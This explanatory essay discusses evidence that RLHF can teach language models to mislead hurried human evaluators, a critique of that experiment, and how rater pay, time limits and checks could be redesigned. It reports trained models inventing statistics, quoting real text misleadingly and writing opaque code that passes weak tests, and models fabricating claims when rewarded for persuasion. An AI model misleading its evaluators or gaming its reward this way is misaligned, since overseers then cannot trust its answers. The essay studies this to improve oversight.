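| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
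|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judges' verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column is the false positive rate. On the reading task, evaluators caught more than half of the starting models' wrong answers but only about a third of the trained models'. With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

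The table also shows roughly where the extra approvals went. If accuracy stayed exactly level, each extra approval of a wrong answer adds one approval and one error, while each extra approval of a right answer adds one approval and removes an error. So

extra approvals of wrong answers = (rise in approval + rise in errors) / 2

For the programs, this gives (14.3 + 14.4) / 2 = 14.35 points, so practically the whole gain in approval came from wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, about 8.4 of the 9.4 points came from wrong answers. With the other reward model, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 10.8 points while approvals of right answers fell by 4.8. By the earlier definition, nearly all of the gain in approval was exploitation.

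Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few easily fooled people did not cause the result. The third setting had only ten evaluators, and its result was barely significant.

### How the wrong answers got through

Both the starting and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong option with made-up statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The starting model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Unlike the trained model, it also sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, which evaluators noticed.

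Some of the evidence the trained model gave was genuine. One question asked whether the rulers of Earth in a science fiction story were robots or aliens. They were robots, but the model quoted real lines that seemed to make them aliens, and the evaluator accepted this. An evaluator can catch an invented quotation by searching the story for it, but has to read the whole story to catch a misleading selection of real ones.

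Evaluators accepted wrong programs because they ran only a few tests. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. One evaluator was completely confident in a program from the trained model after it passed four tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

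The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. In one pair, the evaluator could see that the starting model's program missed a case. They couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they wrote three tests, all of which it passed. On the full set of tests, it passed only 32.6%, against 58.1% for the starting model's program. When code takes longer to understand, evaluators with a ten-minute limit find fewer mistakes.

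### Did pay or time make the evaluators easier to fool?

Laziness does not explain the results, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task with both models. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540 for the other model) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

The pay rewarded accuracy, though less strongly than it seems to. On the reading task, a correct verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, so a mistake cost the evaluator $1.50. In the effort model, reading is worthwhile only once a mistake costs $5.20. Someone who guessed at once would have averaged $2.25 an answer, while someone who worked for three minutes and was wrong 58.5% of the time would have averaged $2.12. These evaluators read anyway, perhaps because the supply of answers was limited and the trial round had removed the people most inclined to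 guess.

The bonus for judging programs was odder because it rewarded claiming certainty. Evaluators earned $9 if they were right and certain, $4 if right and 75% confident, $2 if unsure or if wrong and 75% confident, and $1 if wrong and certain. An evaluator with no idea would expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% confidence and $2 from admitting to being unsure. Wen's team wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and warns against reading the answers as true probabilities. Even so, evaluators fooled by the trained model's wrong programs mostly claimed 75% confidence. They seem to have been reporting real doubt, even though they could expect to earn more by claiming certainty.

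The three-minute limit is a more likely explanation than the pay. At 240 words a minute, an average story takes about 16 minutes to read, so an evaluator could read less than a fifth of it in three minutes, even without reading the argument. Pang and colleagues had already measured how a time limit affects readers of these stories. They paid the same pool of 45 workers to answer four-option questions, with 45 seconds' access to the story in one job and no time limit in the other. Both jobs had accuracy bonuses and paid about $16 or $17 an hour. Workers got 48.2% right with the 45-second limit, while 91.2% of their untimed answers matched the final answer key. The untimed answers had helped to set that key, which inflates the second figure, but three new readers voting together still got 93.5%.

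This is good evidence that time limits reduce accuracy on this material, even when correct answers earn more pay. But 45 seconds is much less than three minutes, and no model was arguing for a wrong answer.

The readers without a time limit took only 50 to 60 minutes to read a story once and answer 20 questions about it, or 2.5 to 3 minutes per question. Wen's evaluators had about as long per question, but they received questions at random and probably rarely got two about the same story.

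Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so they can't show how much it contributed to the false positive rate. They call the limit "decent yet not redundant" and list the lack of evaluators with different abilities among the study's limitations. But one of their additional experiments suggests that time pressure alone didn't cause the rise in false positives. They trained policies directly on whether answers were correct, and had people judge 160 of the same questions. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate rose far less than in the main experiment. The time pressure was presumably the same, so the difference came from what the models had learned.

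The models were not trained on judgments from hurried paid raters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) supplied the verdicts on arguments, and it gave judges no time limit. Chatbot Arena's voters are unpaid and have no quota. So in both reading settings, only the final evaluation was timed. The experiment tests whether a policy trained on unhurried approval fools hurried people, but it provides little evidence about whether training on hurried approval makes a policy worse.

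The programming setting comes closer to that second question. Wen's team found that its evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, then used the two easiest benchmark tests as a stand-in for them. This stand-in matched human verdicts almost as well as another person's verdicts did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). The policy was in effect training against an imitation of a person who checks lightly. It is unknown whether the ten-minute limit caused the light checking, or whether evaluators would write about as few tests if they had an hour.

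Preference raters might also be harder to fool than these evaluators, because they see two answers. Khan and colleagues found that people judged more accurately after reading two AIs argue for opposite answers than after reading one AI argue for a single answer. With AI judges instead of people, accuracy fell when the single AI was made more persuasive and rose when the two debaters were. Seeing two answers doesn't protect raters when both make the same mistake.

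### Training without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on the experiment but instead wrote up its problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR's 2026 blog track. They reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model but without the human evaluators. At first they got the same pattern, in which the reward model's score rose and accuracy slipped.

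But the trained models had stopped answering the questions. In each run, about 98% of the answers were the same letter, either A or B. Even the starting model that Wen's team published chose B 88.5% of the time.

The cause was code that cut the text given to the policy to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models scored each argument without the story, using only the question and the two options.

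A policy in this position and its reward model usually lack the information to determine which option is right, so the policy can earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively. In the Suez Canal example, this would be like hiding the date from both the model and the rater, and we should then expect training to produce confident prose.

The team then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The reward model's score rose along with accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model.

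In one further run, the team kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the missing text can't be the whole cause of that pattern, although the article treats it as the only cause. The change of model or instructions must also have mattered, but the team did not have the computing budget to separate them. The run also doesn't rule out exploitation in the wider sense, because a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat is still gaining approval without improving.

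### How much of the result survives?

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it does not undermine the finding that people with three minutes and the story in front of them approved many more wrong answers from these particular models. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation and tested only one of the three settings.

Their corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody knows how persuasive those wrong answers were. Suppose people approved 70.2% of them, as in the original experiment. Before training, about 51% of answers would be wrong and people would approve 46.7% of those, so 24% of all answers would be wrong and approved. After training, the figure would be 28% × 70.2%, or 20%. People would miss slightly fewer errors overall but be much worse at catching any given one, and a rise in accuracy can't rule this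 out.

Flaws in the experiments weaken the programming result least. The code cut off 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard for people to check. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward was also flawed by design, since two easy tests don't establish that a program works.

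The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They had withheld the story, as earlier studies had done, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They said widely used training software commonly cut long texts, and companies with less computing power might do the same. Above all, they said they had never instructed or rewarded a model to deceive the human evaluators, and had not intended the models to mislead them.

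The last point is fair, but the comparison with hurried people is weak, because a hurried person has the story and can search it for a quotation. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study did not have the story, but software checked each quotation against it and marked those that matched. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of events. The reward models had neither the story nor the checked quotations, so they had less information than any human judge in either study. The original paper lists the reward models' inputs in an appendix, and the story is not among them. But it presents the whole setup as "standard, innocuous practices", although a developer that found its model guessing from a tenth of the text would treat this as a bug.

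Two later studies support the general mechanism, though neither tested paid raters working to a time limit. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, and also increased empty rhetoric, technically true but misleading statements, vague wording and unverified claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for shifting a listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, the models went from about one invented claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps, and they used false information more often than against a neutral listener. If people respond like those listeners, telling raters to be more skeptical will not help much unless they can also check the claims.

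### The experiment nobody has run

To find out whether pay and speed targets make models more misleading, a developer would have to randomize the pay and time limits of the raters whose choices train the model. The reading task suits this experiment well because its answers are known, but a rater can't see them at a glance.

Raters would compare two answers about a story, each with an argument, under one of four contracts assigned at random. Half would have three minutes per comparison and half would have enough time to read the story. Within each half, some would earn a piece rate and others an hourly wage. The researchers would use a pilot to set the rates so that average hourly earnings were about equal, as Mao and colleagues did with their planet hunters. All four groups would judge the same pairs, and the researchers would record how long raters took, since those with a generous limit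 may not use it.

The researchers would then train a reward model and a policy on each group's choices, with the same starting model, number of comparisons and penalty for moving away from that model. Both models would see the full story. The researchers would make A the right answer as often as B and train each policy several times, because a single run can produce a policy that, for example, always answers B.

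Finally, two equal groups of new evaluators would judge every policy, one with three minutes and the other with time to read. This would separate the effect of time pressure during training from its effect during evaluation, which the existing experiment can't do. If policies trained by hurried raters fool both groups more often than the other policies do, hurried labels made the models worse. If all the policies fool hurried evaluators equally often and unhurried ones equally rarely, time pressure matters only when people check the finished model. The main measure would be the false positive rate, but the experiment would also record accuracy, approval and answer length.

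The test would need to be larger than the original. Wen's team calculated its false positive rates from questions that both models got wrong, about 100 in each setting. That is enough to detect a 24-point jump, but detecting a difference between 55% and 65% would take roughly 370 wrong answers per policy, and more if each evaluator judges many of them.

The labels would cost $85,000 before the vendor's fee, which is not expensive by the standards of AI developers. That assumes four groups of 8,500 comparisons, about the number Wen's team used for its first reward model, and raters paid $20 an hour. Two groups would spend three minutes on each comparison, at $8,500 per group, and two would spend twelve minutes, at $34,000 per group. The twelve-minute groups could cost much less if each rater read a story once and then judged 20 pairs about it. Computing would add to the total. A single corrected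 run took Chandna's team about three days on eight high-end chips, so training four policies three times each would occupy the same machine for over a month.

A cheaper first version could test only whether reward models trained on hurried choices more often prefer a wrong answer with a better argument. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) ran a similar experiment. The same annotators labeled three similar sets of comparisons, first with only the conversation and the two answers, then with added guidance about each task, and then with search engines and AI models to help them check. Reward models trained on the guided labels improved by 1.1 points, and those trained on the labels made with search and AI help improved by 3.2. The project changed the raters' tools but not their pay or time limits.

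## Which changes to pay and quotas would help, and what do they cost?

If raters spend more time on each comparison, a fixed budget buys fewer comparisons. For a few percent of its spending, a developer can instead plant pairs in which the worse answer looks better, or have raters slowly redo a sample of its labels. Nobody has tested any of these changes by training a model before and after making the change, so estimates of their value have to rely on the illustrative accuracy curve and on experiments with other kinds of work.

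### What $100,000 buys

At $30 an hour, a three-minute comparison costs $1.50 and a nine-minute one costs $4.50, before the vendor's fee. On the illustrative curve, raters who read for three minutes get 68% of comparisons right, and those who read for nine get 83%.

The table also uses a rule of thumb from learning theory. If raters are right with probability p and make their mistakes at random, each label is worth about (2p − 1)² as much as a label that is never wrong, so a label chosen by coin toss (p = 0.5) is worth nothing.

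| How the developer spends $100,000 | Comparisons judged | Right | Worth in error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One three-minute label each | 66,700 | 68% | 8,700 |
| One six-minute label each | 33,300 | 78% | 10,400 |
| One nine-minute label each | 22,200 | 83% | 9,900 |
| Majority of three three-minute votes | 22,200 | 76% | 6,000 |

Voting is the worst use of the money. Three independent quick votes cost as much as one nine-minute label and are right less often.

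Among single labels, though, the differences are small, which supports buying more labels rather than better ones. Nine-minute labels come out only 14% ahead, or 37% if each comparison also takes a minute to open and submit. Quick labels cover three times as many prompts, which may be worth more than either margin. OpenAI bought single ratings in 2020 for much the same reason. Careful reading also can't make up for missing knowledge, such as when a rater who knows no chemistry judges a chemistry answer.

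Evidence on the harm from random labeling errors is mixed. In one experiment, reward models still performed well with a quarter of their labels replaced at random. But in *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues cite other studies in which noisy labels clearly hurt the trained model, and report noise above 20% in many preference datasets.

The sceptic's arithmetic fails if raters' mistakes aren't random. When hurried raters all choose the longer answer, three votes are no more accurate than one, and accuracy stays at 68%. Buying 66,700 such labels then teaches the reward model more precisely to favour longer answers. Some errors get past any reader, but a developer can give raters a search engine, as NVIDIA did, or hire someone who knows the subject.

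A developer can find out which case it is in for $4,500, the cost of having different raters redo 1,000 quick comparisons at nine minutes each. Going by the curve, the quick and slow labels would disagree on about 380 pairs. If the quick raters' mistakes were random, they would have picked the longer answer in about half of those pairs, or fewer if longer answers are usually better. If they picked it in 60%, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the developer should pay for more reading time before paying for more labels.

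### Paying for time

Hourly pay without a time cap removes the reward for rushing. In the planet-hunting experiment, paying by the minute raised the share of correct marks by about five percentage points and the cost per graph by 40%. At that rate, $100,000 would buy 29% fewer comparisons. OpenAI's hourly contractors also came much closer to its researchers' judgment than the previous year's raters had, but OpenAI had changed many other things too.

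An hourly wage lets raters read carefully but gives them no particular reason to. The lawyers who could spend 20 minutes on each comparison typically spent two minutes. Vendors can also bring back time pressure through "average estimated times", so abolishing piece rates while keeping those estimates changes little. If vendors are worried about idle raters, a timer that stops the task after a few minutes without activity, like the one in the planet-hunting software, does less harm than a limit on reading time.

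Vendors could instead set the time allowance by the length of the text, since software can count the words. One simple rule would allow a minute for every 240 words, plus three minutes for looking things up:

| Words in prompt and both answers | Minutes allowed | Cost at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.7 | $2.33 |
| 1,300 | 8.4 | $4.21 |
| 1,900 | 10.9 | $5.46 |

The rule need not raise the total cost, because a developer can move rater time from short comparisons to long ones. No one has tested this with preference raters.

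The rule raises rating costs when a policy's answers get longer. If training pushes answers from 600 words to 900, each comparison in the next round costs 30% more. A developer that keeps the old allowance saves that money, but its raters then check each sentence less carefully as the policy learns to write longer answers. The vendor should also pay for minutes worked, not minutes allowed. Otherwise, raters who skim will earn the most on the longest answers, where skimming does the most damage.

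### Bonuses for accuracy

A bonus for accurate work can cost less than a raise. In the proofreading experiment, it helped as much as a raise and cost about a third less. But to pay the bonus, the employer has to know which answers are right, and nobody knows that for most comparisons.

Some employers pay for agreement with other raters instead, which is risky when raters share a habit. Suppose two raters read nothing and each independently picks the longer answer 80% of the time. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of pairs. *Counting on Consensus* warns that raw agreement can overstate reliability, and describes Cohen's kappa, a common measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

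κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the software shows the longer answer first half the time, each rater chooses "first" half the time, so chance agreement is 50%. With 68% observed agreement, kappa is (0.68 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.36, which researchers conventionally call "fair", even though neither rater has read the answers. A developer can avoid this by recording each choice as "longer" or "shorter" instead, which raises chance agreement to 68% and lowers kappa to zero. The correction costs nothing and works for any cue that software can detect.

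### A contract for raters

Liu and colleagues' paper also asks what contract a company should offer when it can't see how careful a rater is. In their model, the rater chooses η, the share of comparisons to judge carefully, and tosses a coin on the rest. The company checks n of the rater's choices, and each check comes out in the rater's favor with probability

(1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how informative a check is. If a careful rater always passes, c is 1. If careful people split 85 to 15 on a typical pair, a careful rater will often disagree with a careful expert, so c is about 0.5.

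The paper compares two simple contracts. Under the pass/fail contract, the rater gets a base payment, plus a bonus for passing enough checks. Under the graded contract, pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. Both cost the company more than it would pay if it could see η directly, because luck affects the checks and raters want compensation for uncertain pay.

More checks reduce the role of luck. With ten times as many, the company's loss shrinks to about a tenth under graded pay but only to about a quarter under pass/fail pay. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can make the loss shrink at a faster rate than the graded one. These results favor replacing a single pass mark with pay that rises for each check passed, which also means raters no longer have a mark to aim just above.

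Invented numbers show why the quality of the checks matters so much. Suppose a rater could earn $200 elsewhere in the time a batch of comparisons takes, and judging a share η of the batch carefully feels like a cost of $100 × η². The company wants η to be 0.9, so the rater must get at least $200 + $81, or $281. For a rater who doesn't mind risk, the model gives these contracts:

| What a check reveals | Pay for each percentage point of checks passed | Fixed part of the pay | Total for a rater at η = 0.9 |
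|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | $3.60 | −$61 | $281 |
| c = 0.5 | $7.20 | −$241 | $281 |

The fixed part of the pay is negative because a rater who guesses at random still passes half the checks, and the company has to take back the bonuses for those passes. No vendor can start its raters $241 in debt. If the fixed part can't go below zero, getting the same care costs $342 with good checks and $522 with weak ones, so a company that pays bonuses on weak checks is paying largely for lucky guesses.

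The paper's preferred check, showing raters some comparisons twice, gives a c close to 1 without hiring an expert. But a rater who always picks the longer answer passes every repeat and, under the first contract in the table, earns $299 without reading anything, $18 more than the careful rater. Company checks of this kind would therefore reward picking the longer answer, the habit that does the most harm in training.

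### Gold questions that look wrong

Gold questions catch a rater who just picks the longer or fancier answer if, in some of them, the better answer is shorter or plainer. In their paper on gold questions, Liu and colleagues advise using a few tens to a hundred, because raters can learn to recognize a small set. On most of the six datasets they tried, their reward model's choice matched people's more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. But the model's certainty can come from an answer's length, so a developer would need people to write the pairs in which the better answer is shorter or plainer.

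If an expert on $60 an hour took 20 minutes to write each pair, 100 awkward pairs, in which the longer answer is worse, would cost $2,000, or 2% of the $100,000 budget. If ten of these pairs came up in a rater's work and the pass mark were six, a rater who gets 83% of such pairs right would pass more than 98% of the time. A rater who picks the longer answer 80% of the time would get only two right on average and pass less than 1% of the time. A rater who skims only three comparisons in ten would be much harder to spot, because that rater would still get about 64% of the awkward pairs right.

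Bonuses tied to gold questions reward raters only for catching mistakes that somebody has already found. A policy under training keeps producing new mistakes, and some will be more convincing than any in the test. Developers would have to write new gold pairs from each new policy's answers, because raters could otherwise spot the old pairs by their style, as they could in OpenAI's 2019 project. The expert who writes the pairs can also miss a persuasive error.

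### Keeping the same raters

A rater who expects to keep the job has more to lose by being caught skimming, and has time to learn the guidelines. Training costs little if raters stay. Twenty paid hours of training at $30 an hour costs $600, which adds 20% to the wages of a rater who leaves after 100 hours of rating and 2% to the wages of one who stays for 1,000. The median respondent to the union survey had stayed for a year, long enough to recoup the cost of training.

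The larger cost of a permanent team is paying it when there is nothing to rate. Forty people working 30 hours a week at $30 an hour cost $36,000 a week, so $100,000 would pay them for less than three weeks. With a vendor pool, the developer can stop paying as soon as a project ends, and the raters bear the cost of the time between projects.

Google's better-paid "super raters" came closest to a skilled standing team, but they still worked for GlobalLogic and its staffing firms. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, which summarizes reports from Wired and the Guardian, describes raters with master's degrees or doctorates who still faced ever tighter deadlines, and so had less time to read, before the 2025 dismissals.

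Unlike raters in a changing pool, members of a long-serving team can also acquire the same blind spots, because they train together, share a chat room and learn from the same researchers. Their close agreement will then look like quality. Developers could reduce this risk by sending part of each batch to outsiders who haven't seen the team's discussions.

### Giving fast labels less weight

Rating software already records how long each comparison took, so a developer can give quick labels less weight at almost no cost. When independent raters vote, the best weight for each vote is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that the rater is right. On the accuracy curve, the weight is 0.29 after one minute of reading, 0.76 after three and 1.61 after nine. If two three-minute raters choose one answer and a nine-minute rater chooses the other, the nine-minute rater is slightly more likely to be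 right.

Giving hurried raters' labels less weight, or discarding them, could have a large effect on training. In the earlier example, 30% of labels came from hurried raters, and the share of the policy's answers that used a surface cue rose from 20% to 90%. Counting those labels at half weight would have limited the rise to about 68%, and discarding them would have kept the share at 20%.

The time a rater spends is a poor guide to which labels are hurried, because people are also quick when a comparison is easy. It stops being informative once it affects pay, because raters can leave a comparison open while they do something else. The safest use of timing data is to discard only labels made impossibly fast. For example, finishing a 1,300-word comparison in 40 seconds would require reading at about eight times the average speed.

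### AI judges and written criteria

AI judges aren't paid, so pay gives them no reason to rush. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, judging a 1,300-word comparison costs about a cent, so judging 100,000 of them costs around $1,000. That would leave $99,000 of the budget for 22,000 nine-minute human checks. The developer could use these on the pairs where it trusts the AI judge least.

According to Slashdot's summary, internal documents seen by Wired suggest that GlobalLogic was using its human raters to train an AI system to rate answers automatically, with the aim of replacing them. If so, the raters' deadlines could affect ratings for years, because an AI judge trained on hurried ratings can keep repeating the raters' shortcuts after they have left.

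Written grading criteria reduce the cost of checking more, because the developer pays for it once per prompt instead of once per comparison. For the question about the Suez Canal, a person could look up the date once and write that a correct answer must give 17 November 1869. A program or an AI judge could then apply that rule to every answer the model writes to that prompt. If an expert on $60 an hour spends half an hour on each prompt, $100,000 buys criteria for about 3,300 prompts.

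Raters paid per prompt to write grading criteria still gain by rushing. A wrong date in the criteria affects the grading of every answer to that prompt, while a mistaken comparison spoils only one label, so a slow second check of the criteria is worth more than one anywhere else in the process. Criteria also leave out whatever the writer didn't think of, and they work better for questions with definite answers than for judging the pacing of a story.

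### What outside rules could require

Companies have said more about catching bad raters than about giving good raters enough time. Scale's statements about spam and screen recording and Google's statements about auditing its suppliers include no promise about minutes per comparison. If only one vendor gave raters more time, it might lose the contract to a faster rival, so a rule that applied to all vendors could help.

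*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is the closest thing to such a rule. It covers platforms that organize paid work by individuals and use automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. It applies to online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, as long as the work is done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. Scale's Outlier appears to meet these conditions for its contractors in the EU. Platforms can't avoid the rules by hiring through subcontractors, because the subcontractors' workers must have the same protection.

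The directive doesn't set pay rates or limit quotas. Its strongest effect on pay would be indirect, through employment status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Timers, scores and suspensions look like direction and control, but national courts will decide whether they count.

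Raters paid per comparison would generally be entitled to any applicable minimum wage if they were employees. If the fee is $3 and the minimum is $15 an hour, a rater who takes more than twelve minutes per comparison gets a top-up, so reading longer doesn't lower their hourly pay. Faster raters would still earn more by speeding up, and the vendor would have a new reason to dismiss slow ones.

Other articles address raters' lack of information by requiring platforms to tell people what their automated systems monitor, which factors count most in automated decisions, and why they refuse payment. A human must make any decision to suspend an account, and a worker who asks for a review must get a written reply with reasons within two weeks. These rights also cover the self-employed, except some who count as business users under another EU law. Another article forbids using automated monitoring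 to put "undue pressure" on workers, which could include setting a harsh timer, but it protects only people who count as employees.

Few raters can use these rights yet. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and all but four missed the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. They also found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so raters in countries that missed the deadline will have to wait. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, and last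 year it fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a whistleblower directive.

A treaty could reach further. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, adopted the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) in June 2026. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts historic rules for app-based workers* describes it as covering data work. Governments that ratify it must make platforms disclose automated monitoring, and must ensure that workers who count as employees get at least any applicable minimum wage. They need only consider ensuring a minimum wage for self-employed workers.

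The treaty doesn't directly address unpaid waiting, which takes some raters many hours a week. Subasinghe argues in *Making Gig Work Pay* that older ILO treaties already entitle employees to pay for time spent at an employer's disposal. Subasinghe is legal director of a transport workers' union federation, and governments may read those treaties more narrowly.

The convention takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, and binds only countries that have ratified it. The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and fourteen others abstained, including India and the United Kingdom, according to Bot Populi. The American raters who described Google's deadlines would gain nothing from it unless a later US government ratified it.
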